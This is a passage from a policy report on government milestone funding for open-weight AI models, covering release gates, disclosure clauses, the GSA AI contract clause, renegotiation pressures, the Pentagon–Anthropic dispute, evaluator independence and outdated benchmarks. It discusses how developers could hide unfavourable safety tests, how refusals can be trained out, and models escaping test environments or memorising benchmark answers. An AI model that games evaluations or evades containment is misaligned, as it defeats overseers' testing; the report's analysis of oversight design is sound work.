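It should not close the gap completely, because a team that stands to gain $40 million from release will spend up to $20 million on a repair that has an even chance of success, which is what the public wants. If the team could sell access to the withheld model on its own servers without restriction, it might earn more than by giving the weights away. It would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the public would have paid half the cost of an ordinary commercial product. The agreement could allow such sales but direct most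 of the income to the agency until it has recovered its $100 million.

### Objections to a gate

Fist objected in his 2025 testimony that other developers will soon publish equally dangerous models anyway. They probably will, but a delay can still be useful. If a gate holds back a model and a rival publishes an equally dangerous one five months later, defenders gain five months and users go without the model for that time. That can be a good exchange only if defenders use the time. NTIA also argued that restrictions on open weights work best before an ability first appears in an open model. The case for a gate is therefore strongest when a funded model would be the first open model with a dangerous ability, and weak when several others already have it.

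The gate in a milestone agreement is not a licence if the developer can refuse the money and publish whatever it likes. Others will object that a gate is a licence under another name, and critics with quite different politics have said this about the federal review. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the review as an involuntary system of approval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a real licensing system without an existing statute or a new law.

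That condition is easy to break. If officials hinted that a developer who declined might have trouble with export controls, the choice would no longer be free. It might not be free either if the agency controlled something that start-ups could not get elsewhere, such as enough chips. To keep the gate within the bounds of a contract, the agency should apply it only to the funded model and versions derived from it. The agency should admit that even this will feel much like a licence to a start-up with no other source of money.

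The gate does not apply to developers who take no public money. A rival could publish its model while the funded team was still waiting for day 90, although the funded team does receive $100 million in return for accepting the gate. Fortune reported a similar observation about the August framework, that leaving out open-weight models might help companies that are trying to catch up. The agency could offer other developers a free evaluation if they agreed to accept the board's decision. A few might want one to reassure cautious customers, but most probably wouldn't. Chinese laboratories are even harder to reach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the federal framework, which relies on the cooperation of developers, is no better suited to them. A government that wants to control every dangerous release needs legislation and agreements with other countries.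 The only argument for the narrower gate is that a government should not pay for a dangerous model and then let its developer publish it untested.

The most serious objection for a funder is that a model that may never be released is not much of a public good. A hospital or start-up can't build its plans on it, and a politician who promised an American answer to Kimi may have nothing to show. Funding several teams reduces this risk. In the earlier example, each team had a 60% chance of finishing. If the board then approves four out of five finished models, each team has a 48% chance of publishing one. The chance that at least one team does so is 73% with two teams and 86% with three, compared with 94% for three teams if no approval were needed. The true figures with board approval would be somewhat lower, because the board judges every model against the same rivals, and whatever makes one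 too dangerous may affect the others.

The agency can also ask each team for a smaller or less capable model along with the main one. The evaluator would have to test it too, but it would be more likely to pass, and most downloads of open models are of small ones. Users could then use it while the board considered the main one. The agency should promise tested models to the public, but not a release date for any particular model.

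## What the developer and the funder must disclose

The release board depends on the developer for much of its evidence, including the data record, the early test results and the list of known faults. The agreement must specify what the developer has to hand over, to whom and by when. The agency must also tell taxpayers what it paid for and why it let the developer publish the model.

### What open weights leave out

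Publishing a model's weights lets anyone test the model, but it doesn't disclose everything that matters, because nobody can reliably work out from the weights which documents the developer used in training. For example, a researcher who finds that a model knows a lot about nerve agents can't tell from the weights whether the developer filtered its data badly or didn't filter it at all.

The weights also don't show what the developer discarded. Moonshot published only the filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so outsiders know only from Moonshot's voluntary report that the unfiltered version was better at hacking.

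Unreported tests are a bigger problem, because a developer can make a model look safe by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks of a dangerous kind, and the developer tests it on eight different sets of 100 tasks. The scores will typically vary by about 5 points either way by chance, and the lowest of the eight will average about 43%. If the developer publishes only the lowest score, the result is real, but it makes the model look about 7 points less dangerous than it is.

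The developer should register each safety test with the evaluator before running it, and later report a result for every registered test. This takes a few minutes per test and makes missing results easy to spot. It won't stop a developer from running tests in secret, though the evaluator can ask the developer's staff about them.

### Who needs which information

The agency needs accounts to check that the developer is paying its share of the costs, training records to check that training is going as described, and security plans to judge how well the developer protects the weights from theft. It doesn't need its own copy of the training data, which would be expensive to store and would give thieves another target.

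The evaluator also needs earlier checkpoints, which help it see when a dangerous ability appeared, and the training data, which may explain why. It needs time with the people who trained the model, because developers seldom record their reasons for an odd decision. The agreement should let engineers speak to the evaluator without a manager present and forbid the developer from punishing them for what they say. It should also set dates for all this access, such as two weeks with the data before the 60 days of testing begin, so that the evaluator doesn't neglect the access the way NASA neglected Boeing's simulator data.

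The public needs the test results, a description of the data sources, incident reports and the agreement. Hospitals and companies can then judge whether the model suits them, and outside researchers can catch the evaluator's mistakes. Some material should stay private, such as the list of documents that a biology filter removed, which would help somebody who wanted to make a weapon find useful information.

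### The federal clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many of the federal government's routine purchases, has written a contract clause for language models. It circulated a draft in March 2026 and a milder one in June. In late September it issued the final text as a "class deviation", which lets it change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and formal rulemaking was still to come in late November.

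The General Services Administration's (GSA) AI contract clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, increases its bias or worsens its performance. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government may run its own tests and stop using the model at any time.

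These deadlines are a good starting point for a milestone agreement, but GSA mainly wanted to protect the government's data and the people in government who use the model. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft also exempted contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets. A funded developer couldn't have this exemption, because the evaluator needs the weights and the training software.

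The June draft would have required contractors to pass some of their duties to other companies, including whoever trained or published the model. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected on behalf of small technology companies and asked for an exemption for developers who publish weights but host no service. These developers usually release their work under licences that disclaim responsibility, so a contractor who downloads a model has no way to impose new duties on them. ACT predicted that many small developers would stop publishing models if that could bring federal obligations they couldn't meet.

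PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. Nvidia warned that the draft would shut these developers out of government work even though they might never receive any government data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells platforms that can run other companies' models, complained that GSA would hold it responsible for models it didn't control. Both complaints are reasonable, but exempting both the developers and the platform sellers would have left nobody responsible for the models.

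GSA accepted much of the first objection. Under the final clause, contractors pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer that just uploads its weights appears to be exempt. GSA still treats open models differently according to how much their developers disclose. Contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign control for a fully open model, but this exception doesn't cover models released only as weights.

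ACT's argument doesn't justify exempting a developer from disclosure under a milestone agreement. It is a good argument against a clause meant to protect data, because a developer that never receives the data can't leak it. But under a milestone agreement the danger comes from the weights, whoever hosts them, and the developer has signed the agreement, is taking public money and knows better than anyone what went into the model. ACT is right that a developer can't report what strangers do on their own computers. The agreement should therefore cover what the developer does and learns, and should place no duties on people who later build on the model.

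### Disclosure clauses and their cost

Suppose a company with 30 employees has a two-year, $20 million project, then a year of follow-up duties. The table lists six clauses and a rough guess at the work each would require from the company.

| Clause | What the developer does | Deadline | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights in data | Records each dataset's source, size, date, licence and filtering, and lets the agency share the record | Before training, then monthly | 120 |
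| Audit | Shows the agency's auditor its accounts and security arrangements | Twice during the project | 40 |
| Incident reports | Reports thefts, leaks, escapes from test environments and any serious misuse it learns of | 72 hours, with a full report after 30 days | 25 |
| Notice of important changes | Reports any change on an agreed list | Seven days | 15 |
| Publication of results | Publishes the result of every registered safety test | On release, or 90 days after a refusal | 50 |
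| Exception for hazardous detail | Asks the evaluator to approve each omission | Before publication | 10 |

The total is 260 working days, or about a year's work for one employee. At $1,000 a day, it would cost $260,000, which is 1.3% of the project's budget. A company with a $200 million project that needed twice as much time would spend 0.26% of its budget. The agency could provide standard forms and pay the small company's $260,000, which would be a small expense compared with losing a developer like Motif.

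**Rights in data.** The agency should check the data record before the first payment, because keeping it takes much less work than reconstructing it later. The agency needs the right to share the record with other developers, but it can't demand the right to share every dataset, because the developer may hold some under licences that forbid it. The evaluator can inspect those on the developer's computers. The greater burden on a small company may be legal, since copyright owners can use a public list of sources to work out whom to sue. The agency could let an open-weight developer publish only broad categories and its largest sources, while the evaluator sees the full list. The public could then check less, and this wouldn't work for a fully open model, whose developer has promised to publish the data.

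The auditor should concentrate on who can copy the weights and on the price the developer charges for its own computing, since a high price can inflate the developer's cost share. A small company may not have an accounting system designed for government work, and building one could take far more than 40 days, so the agency should accept ordinary business accounts supported by invoices.

**Incident reports.** Few companies will understand a theft within 72 hours, so the first report should state only what happened and how the company has responded. The company must also keep the evidence. GSA's June draft required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident and to delete government data when the contract ended. ACT pointed out that a company that had an incident shortly before its contract ended might be unable to do both. A milestone agreement should give the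 duty to preserve evidence priority over the duty to delete data. The agency should then publish a summary, because users can protect themselves only if they know about the fault. If the details would help attackers, the agency can delay publication until the developer has a corrected version, but for no more than 90 days.

**Notice of important changes.** The June draft defined an important change as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. ACT replied that contractors make hundreds or even thousands of changes a day that might qualify, and that officials could do little with so many reports. A short list of reportable changes works better, and could include a new data source that makes up more than 1% of the training data, a component borrowed from another model, a weaker filter, a new location for the weights, a change of owner and the departure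 of the head of safety. This list would have required Naver to report its Alibaba components before the judging.

A notice is also more useful if someone can test the change. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that GSA's final clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests by the buyer. A funded developer that weakens a filter could likewise give the evaluator checkpoints from before and after the change.

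**Publication of results.** A bad result can frighten off investors, especially if rival companies publish nothing. The evaluator can make this fairer by publishing the rivals' scores on the same tests. The developer should be able to reply to the evaluator's report, but not to delay it or remove anything from it. If the board withholds the model, the public should still learn which danger led to that decision.

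**Exception for hazardous detail.** The developer and the evaluator may leave out working attack code, laboratory instructions and the method for retraining the model to be dangerous. They must still publish the scores, the type of test and the conclusion. The evaluator should decide on each omission, because the developer has an incentive to call anything embarrassing hazardous. The evaluator should also publish the number of passages removed and review them after a year. These decisions may delay a small company's technical report by a few weeks, so the evaluator should have a deadline for making them, perhaps ten working days.

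Outside researchers who help with the tests should only have to keep information confidential and report what they find. ACT noticed that GSA's June draft might have treated such researchers as developers just because they tested a model, which could have discouraged them from helping.

### What the agency should publish

The agency should tell developers how it will judge them before they sign, even though the White House has kept its framework for testing models secret. Under the June draft, the government could have kept its test methods secret until it was about to end a contract. ACT accepted that companies might prepare their models for any test they had seen, but it wanted a general description at signing that the government could not change later. Asking for a description is reasonable, but if the government could never change it, the evaluator could not update its tests to cover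 new dangers.

The public may know even less than the developer. Other transactions are exempt from many of the documentation rules for ordinary contracts. In its 2011 audit of NASA's milestone agreements, GAO found that NASA didn't require officials to document their assessments of the cost and the legal form. By then, NASA had paid companies $833.1 million under such agreements. It had also removed the outdated chapter on them from its guide and hadn't finished the replacement.

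An earlier GAO audit that year had called for training to correct unreliable data in NASA's database of agreements, though it covered a different kind of agreement, in which partners repay NASA's costs. Both audits are now old, and NASA accepted the later audit's recommendations. But record-keeping is still a weakness when agencies buy AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommends that GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs require officials to collect lessons from these purchases systematically so that other agencies can use them, and all four agreed.

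The figures for Orbital's milestones come from three sources that appeared between 2011 and 2014, too late for anyone who wanted to know in 2010 whether the company was on schedule. An AI program should publish the same information in one place while it is still spending the money:

- On signing, it publishes the agreement, including each milestone, its price and the standard the developer must meet. It also explains why it chose this legal form and why the price is reasonable.
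- Within five working days of each payment, it publishes the amount, the result and the evaluator's confirmation.
- Within ten working days of any change to the agreement, it publishes the old and new wording, who asked for the change and why.
- When the board decides on a release, the agency publishes the decision and the reasons, with only hazardous details removed.

An entry for a change might read as follows:

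> In Change 2, dated 14 March 2028, the agency moved the third milestone from 30 June to 30 September 2028. The developer asked for this extension, its second, because its chips arrived late. The $25 million payment and the safety evaluations are unchanged.

Companies will want to keep more of this secret. They have a good case for withholding what they pay for chips or how an unreleased design works. Their case is weak for withholding the standard they must meet to earn a public payment, though such standards are often withheld in the fusion program. Publishing the payments will also show each developer what the others receive, which could make the next negotiation harder. It will reveal little new if the agency has offered everyone the same published prices.

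The release decision is the hardest to publish in full, because precise reasons may help attackers find vulnerabilities. The board could say that a model found serious flaws in hospital software but not name the software. The agency should give the complete reasons to its inspector general and the responsible committees of Congress, so that someone outside the program can check whether the omissions are justified.

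## Keeping the conditions from being bargained away

If an agency publishes every change to its agreements, outsiders can see when it gives up a safety condition, but they can't stop it. Even without a bribe, officials may give up a condition because they fear that the developer will leave or that a project will fail after years of work. A politician may want something else from the company, or another department may want a model with fewer restrictions. American agencies have yielded to or applied each of these pressures in the past decade or so.

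### Boeing's higher prices

Before signing, an agency can choose among several developers. Afterwards it depends on the ones it chose, and a developer can use this to demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose a team in the $200 million example has just passed its mid-training checkpoint. The agency has paid it $30 million and will owe up to $70 million more. If the team quits, a replacement will cost the full $100 million, so the agency saves money by granting any demand for less than $30 million extra. It may grant a larger one if it can't accept the delay of switching teams.

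Instead of money, the team could ask for a shorter safety evaluation or a looser limit on hacking ability. These cost the agency's budget nothing, so an official with no money to spare may find them easier to grant.

NASA's crew program shows how agreed terms can be renegotiated even under a fixed-price contract. Boeing's 2014 contract set prices for its Starliner missions, but in 2016 NASA agreed to pay $287.2 million more for the third through sixth missions. NASA expected an 18-month gap in flights to the space station in 2019 and wanted Boeing to help fill it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* attributes the higher payments to Boeing's 13-month delay in completing a design review and its request for higher prices than the contract specified.

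NASA also wanted to keep two companies in the program. Senior officials believed that Boeing could not afford to continue without the extra money, according to an audit passage in *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA “Overpaid” Boeing*. But NASA never asked SpaceX whether it could help fill the gap, UPI (2019) reported. The inspector general also found that simple schedule changes could have saved $144 million (Roulette, 2019, *Boeing received 'unnecessary' contract boost for astronaut capsule, watchdog says*).

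The inspector general questioned $187 million of the extra payments. NASA strongly rejected the finding that it had overpaid, and Boeing said it had given NASA more flexibility in return. The auditors acknowledged that they were judging a 2016 decision with hindsight. NASA had good reason to fear a gap in flights, since the alternative was a Russian Soyuz spacecraft, which takes three years to build. Still, NASA could have asked SpaceX for an offer at almost no cost. By June 2026, Starliner had flown none of the four missions.

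### Carbon-capture plants that nobody built

An agency may also waive its own controls because it is unwilling to let a project fail. Starting in 2009, the Energy Department spent $1.1 billion on 11 projects to capture and store carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) reports that nearly $684 million went to eight coal projects, only one of which produced a working facility. The other three projects, at industrial sites, received about $438 million, and two of them began operating, according to Offshore Energy's *U.S. needs better mechanisms to oversee funding of CCS projects, GAO warns*.

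Much of this was bad luck. Natural gas became cheaper, which made coal power less profitable, and nobody knew whether there would be a market for captured carbon. But GAO also found that senior managers had told the department to bypass some of its cost controls to help struggling coal projects. As a result, the department spent almost $300 million more than planned on four facilities that were never built.

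If a project has already cost $100 million and needs another $20 million, managers can either pay or admit that they have wasted $100 million. Paying seems cheap by comparison, and even cheaper the next time, when they have spent $120 million. Like a team deciding whether to quit, they should ignore what they have already spent, but that is hard to do with a project they have publicly defended.

The controls in this case protected money rather than public safety. A release gate would probably come under even more pressure, because the board decides when the model is finished and the agency has paid for most of it. If the other teams have already quit, officials will know that a refusal leaves them with no model to release. Better rules for choosing projects would help, since a weak project is more likely to need rescuing. GAO criticised how the department selected and negotiated the coal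 projects, and in 2024 it stressed that better oversight was crucial because the department was due to spend another $12 billion on carbon capture.

### How Intel's milestones disappeared

In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to subsidise Intel's American chip factories under the 2022 CHIPS Act, with payments tied to milestones. In August 2025 the two sides removed the milestones, and Intel received about $5.7 billion sooner than planned, according to Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025). In return, Intel issued the department 274.6 million shares and a warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more, and placed another 158.7 million shares in escrow for it (Intel, 2025).

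To keep the money, Intel only had to show that it had already spent $7.9 billion on eligible projects, according to ChannelNews' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived*. The Commerce Department also gave up its right to a share of the cash from very profitable projects and dropped some workforce requirements.

One argument for the exchange is that the government received shares that might rise in value, whereas the original agreement had promised it mainly factories. But the government also gave up its best means of making Intel build those factories. The parties signed the share agreement on 22 August 2025 and completed it five days later. Intel's amendment describes the original award as an "other transaction", the form NASA used for COTS. The flexibility that attracts companies to other transactions also makes it easier for a later administration to rewrite them.

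Intel still can't use the money for dividends or share buybacks, and the agreement still limits some changes of control and expansion in certain countries. The restrictions on buybacks and foreign expansion are in the CHIPS Act itself. But the department had negotiated the milestones with Intel, which may be why it could drop them so easily.

An agency that exchanged its milestones for shares in an AI developer would also have a financial interest in the release decision. Suppose the government owned 10% of a developer, and publishing a successful model would add $2 billion to the company's value. The government would gain $200 million if the release board approved publication, twice what it had paid for the model. The board's members would know this even if nobody mentioned it. Hedlin's proposal for open models avoids the problem because the government would take no shares.

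### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government departments can also want fewer safeguards. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its contracts for AI services. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

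The department argued that the military, not a company, should decide how to use its tools within the law. According to CBS News, officials also worried that the restrictions could get in the way during an emergency, such as a missile launch against the United States. They feared that forces would get used to a model and then find it unavailable when they urgently needed it. Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

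In February Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic from government work as a risk to the supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for industries essential to national security, to compel it to provide Claude. The company still refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the exclusion and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

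The courts reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban, although she agreed the department could choose any supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority considered it reasonable to fear that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

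On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The dispute also affected other companies. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards on the department's unclassified systems. An official acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with them. CCIA, an association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves other contractors unsure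 what might count as a supply-chain risk.

The developer of an open-weight model has less to bargain over, because the military can download the model and train out any refusals itself. Anthropic was in a similar position in one respect, because it could not see how the department used Claude or shut the model down once it was running on the department's systems. Its restrictions were therefore only promises in a contract.

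A department could still pressure a funded developer if it wanted a model that the board had withheld, or disliked something the developer had said about the model's dangers. A start-up with several federal customers might give way to protect its other contracts. The milestone agreement can state that refusing to weaken a safeguard is not a breach, and that a military version requires a separate contract. But the agency that signed it can't stop another department from cancelling its own business with the developer.

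### Signs an outsider could look for

Outsiders will rarely see the conversation in which an official gives way, but they can look for the signs below. Each may also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agency raises a price or weakens a test after a developer says it may leave, without asking another team for an offer | The developer has used the agency's dependence on it | The agency asked for extra work |
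| Senior managers approve payments that the project's own staff would have stopped | They are keeping a failing project alive | They know about new evidence that the staff have not seen |
| One amendment removes several conditions and gives the government something unrelated to the model | The government has traded the conditions for something else it wants | The conditions were obsolete |
| The agency weakens a safeguard after a request from a department that wants to use the model | A powerful customer has overruled the evaluator | The safeguard blocked legitimate work |

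Safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the court found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result.

One waiver proves little, but a pattern can be informative. If an agency has granted 19 of 20 requests from developers to relax safety conditions, it is probably not judging each request on its merits. Outsiders can calculate this rate only if the agency publishes the requests it refuses as well as those it grants.

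### What the protections cost

Funding a second team weakens a developer's threat to leave, because the agency may still get a model from the other one. In the earlier example, each additional team costs the agency $77 million on average. But NASA had two companies and still paid Boeing more, partly because it was determined to keep both. An agency should therefore plan to need only one finished model. It should also ask the other team for an offer before it agrees to any increase. It has good reason to keep the competition open to new teams as well, because if only one team is left, the agency has no alternative when that team threatens to leave.

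Publishing amendments works better if outsiders have time to object. The agency could delay any change that weakens a safety condition until 30 days after publication, and let changes that strengthen one take effect at once if they don't add to the developer's costs. If the last stage of training costs $80 million and takes ten months, a team that had to stop for those 30 days would lose about $8 million, but in most cases it could continue under the old terms. The public could read Intel's new terms because Intel, as a listed company, filed them with the financial regulator. A private start-up usually has no such duty, so the agreement has to require publication.

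**Limits on later employment.** A program official or evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to favor it. The agency could forbid them to work for developers for two years after they leave, but this might make them impossible to hire. Someone who earns $200,000 in government and could earn $1 million at an AI company would give up $1.6 million over two years if no other company would hire them. Very few companies train leading models, so a ban that covered all of them would come close to a ban on working in the field.

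A more realistic rule would be a one-year ban on working for only those developers a person has judged. The agency could pay departing members during that year, which would cost $1 million for a five-member release board at $200,000 each. The ban still wouldn't deter someone willing to wait a year for a much better salary. The agency could also recruit people near the end of their careers or from universities, though some academics depend on AI companies for research money.

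Putting conditions in a statute makes them harder for officials to trade away. A law could specify who appoints the evaluator and the release board, forbid publication before the board decides, and require a written reason for every waiver. It should leave the test tasks and numerical limits to experts, because Congress would take too long to update them. Even a short law could take years to pass, and a later Congress could repeal it.

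A statute also needs someone who will enforce it. The law behind the designation that Judge Lin struck down required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure would do. The record described no alternative that the department had considered, which gave Anthropic a specific omission to challenge. But the company took six months to win, and a model's weights could spread around the world in that time. Anthropic also had a reason to sue, because the government had harmed it. If an agency and a developer agree to drop a safety test, neither will go to court. The statute should therefore let the evaluator or an inspector general suspend a release until a court or an independent panel has reviewed the change.

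Automatic stops take some decisions away from officials. For example, the payment office could be unable to release money for the fourth milestone without the evaluator's signature. The stop would have to be outside the program managers' control, since the Energy Department's managers bypassed theirs. But an automatic rule also stops good projects. SpaceX and Orbital were both nearly three years late, so a rule that ended every COTS agreement after a one-year delay would have ended the program's two successes. It is safer to use automatic stops for missing safety evidence and for spending above a fixed limit, and to let a person decide about delays. Paperwork mistakes could still leave a small company without money, so the rule should include a quick way to correct them.

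### Who should hire the evaluator

The program office wants a finished model and the developer usually wants to publish it, so neither should choose the evaluator or control its income. Congress could give the testing budget to a different body, such as an inspector general's office or a science agency with no stake in the program. That body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and pick one at random for each model. The evaluator would earn a fixed fee whatever it found and would not lose future work because of an unwelcome report.

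The cost is modest compared with the project's. If 20 specialists work for 60 days at $2,000 a day, their time costs $2.4 million. The hacking clause also allows $1 million of computing to retrain the developer's model and $1 million to retrain each of two rivals' models. The total is $5.4 million, or 2.7% of a $200 million project, although retraining for other dangers would add to it.

An evaluator chosen by lot may need time to learn how a developer's software works, and may not be the one best qualified to test for a particular danger. Independence can also make evaluators too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful model. The appointing body could review old evaluations each year for false alarms as well as missed dangers, and publish its findings.

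Moving the evaluator to another agency offers only limited protection from the president. When Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, several, including the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, complied the same day. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent regulator, refused a request to authorise the model. A university or nonprofit with a five-year contract would be harder to command, especially if Congress had already provided the money, but the government could still threaten its other grants.

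### The auditors promised under the White House accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September may produce some candidates. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

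These auditors will not have the independence that a milestone program needs. Each company hires its own, and the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also have to hire them before the control standards are due, so the first auditors may have to agree with their clients on what to check. Nothing in the arrangement rewards an auditor for being stricter than its client wants, though a company could choose a strict auditor to win its customers' trust.

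The audits may also check the wrong things. An auditor can confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures without finding out what its model could do after somebody retrains it. Arcee and Reflection AI, the companies most likely to need milestone payments, did not sign the accord, so it does not cover them.

Even so, the accord could help with the shortage of qualified people. In a year or two, some firms may have staff who have seen how several leading developers protect their weights and record their tests. The agency could use them to audit a funded developer's security and accounts, which is closer to their work for the six companies than testing for dangerous abilities would be. They may be expensive at first, because the agency will be competing for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

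The appointing body should require such a firm to disclose all its income from AI companies before putting it on the list of evaluators. It should exclude any firm that has worked for the developer or a direct competitor in the past two years. OpenAI and Nvidia publish open-weight models, so a firm that audits either of them could gain by judging a funded rival harshly. If this rule excludes nearly every qualified firm, the body could accept one with a disclosed conflict and pay a second evaluator to repeat a random tenth of its tests.

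## Keeping the program from falling behind

An independent evaluator is of little use if the agreement requires it to run outdated tests. Public agreements take months to negotiate and years to carry out, so by the end, the target, the tests and even the choice of companies may be out of date.

### A target that is 21 months old

Suppose that on 3 December 2026 an agency chooses a team to build an open-weight model as good as the best one then available, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model scores 337 on the index that Raschka uses, a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Negotiations take 12 months, a month less than in the fusion program, and training takes nine. In September 2028 the team delivers a model that scores exactly 337. The target is now 21 months old, and the model is 733 days behind the closed ones. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it. The release board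 would then need up to another 100 days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. After 21 months at their current pace, open models would handle tasks about 40 times as long, or 14 times as long at the closed models' pace. Neither trend is certain to last, but progress would have to slow sharply for a target set in 2026 to be of much use in 2028.

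The number of new models is a less reliable guide. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The last of them scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' main index, but it cost about 17% less per task. A target based only on scores can therefore become outdated as running costs fall, so the agreement should also limit what the model costs to run.

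Even Google has trouble predicting its own releases. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the company's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, was still unreleased in early September. A small team can hardly promise a specific score on a set date 21 months ahead.

Publishing the terms in advance could cut the negotiation to a month, which would make the target 10 months old at delivery instead of 21. The agency could also try to forecast progress and set a higher target. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so an agency that had extended the earlier trend would have set its target too low.

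### Measuring against other open models

The agreement can avoid forecasting by tying the target to whatever other developers have published:

When the developer delivers its final weights, the evaluator runs the Annex A tests on them and on the leading open-weight models. The developer earns the full payment if its model scores at least as high as every model published 90 or more days earlier. It earns half if its model only matches those published 180 or more days earlier. It earns nothing if its model scores below the minimum in Annex A.

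The 90 days give the team time to react. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 27 days before Amazon published Ergo, and Kimi scored 14 points higher. If Amazon had promised to match the best open model on the day of release, it would have failed. Under the 90-day rule, that version of Kimi would not have counted.

The minimum score protects the agency if other companies stop publishing weights, as Chinese companies might if Beijing restricted releases. Without it, the team could earn the full payment for matching a model that anyone could already download when the parties signed the contract. The minimum should therefore be somewhat higher than the best open model's score on the day of signing.

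A moving target is riskier for the team, so the team will want more money to accept it. In the $200 million example, the team earns $25 million for the finished model. If the team thinks it has a 90% chance of meeting a fixed target, that payment is worth $22.5 million to it on average. If it had only a 75% chance of meeting a moving target, the payment would have to rise to $30 million to be worth as much. If it also had a 20% chance of earning half the payment for a narrow miss, a full payment of about $26.5 million would be enough, and a team that narrowly missed could still continue to the safety evaluations.

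A fixed target is simpler and cheaper when the need doesn't change. For example, a model that gives farmers correct advice about crop disease 95% of the time is just as useful no matter what Kimi can do. A moving target suits a program meant to keep up with other open models. If a formula in the agreement sets that target, the funder and the team have little to negotiate later, unlike with South Korea's planned moving target.

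### When a benchmark wears out

A target also becomes useless if the test it relies on does. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using it.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and judged 59.4% of them faulty. Some tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. The leading models that OpenAI checked could also reproduce parts of some problems or solutions, because these were in their training data.

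The faulty problems make up about 16% of the set. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. If an agency had set a milestone of 90%, it would have been paying largely for memorised answers.

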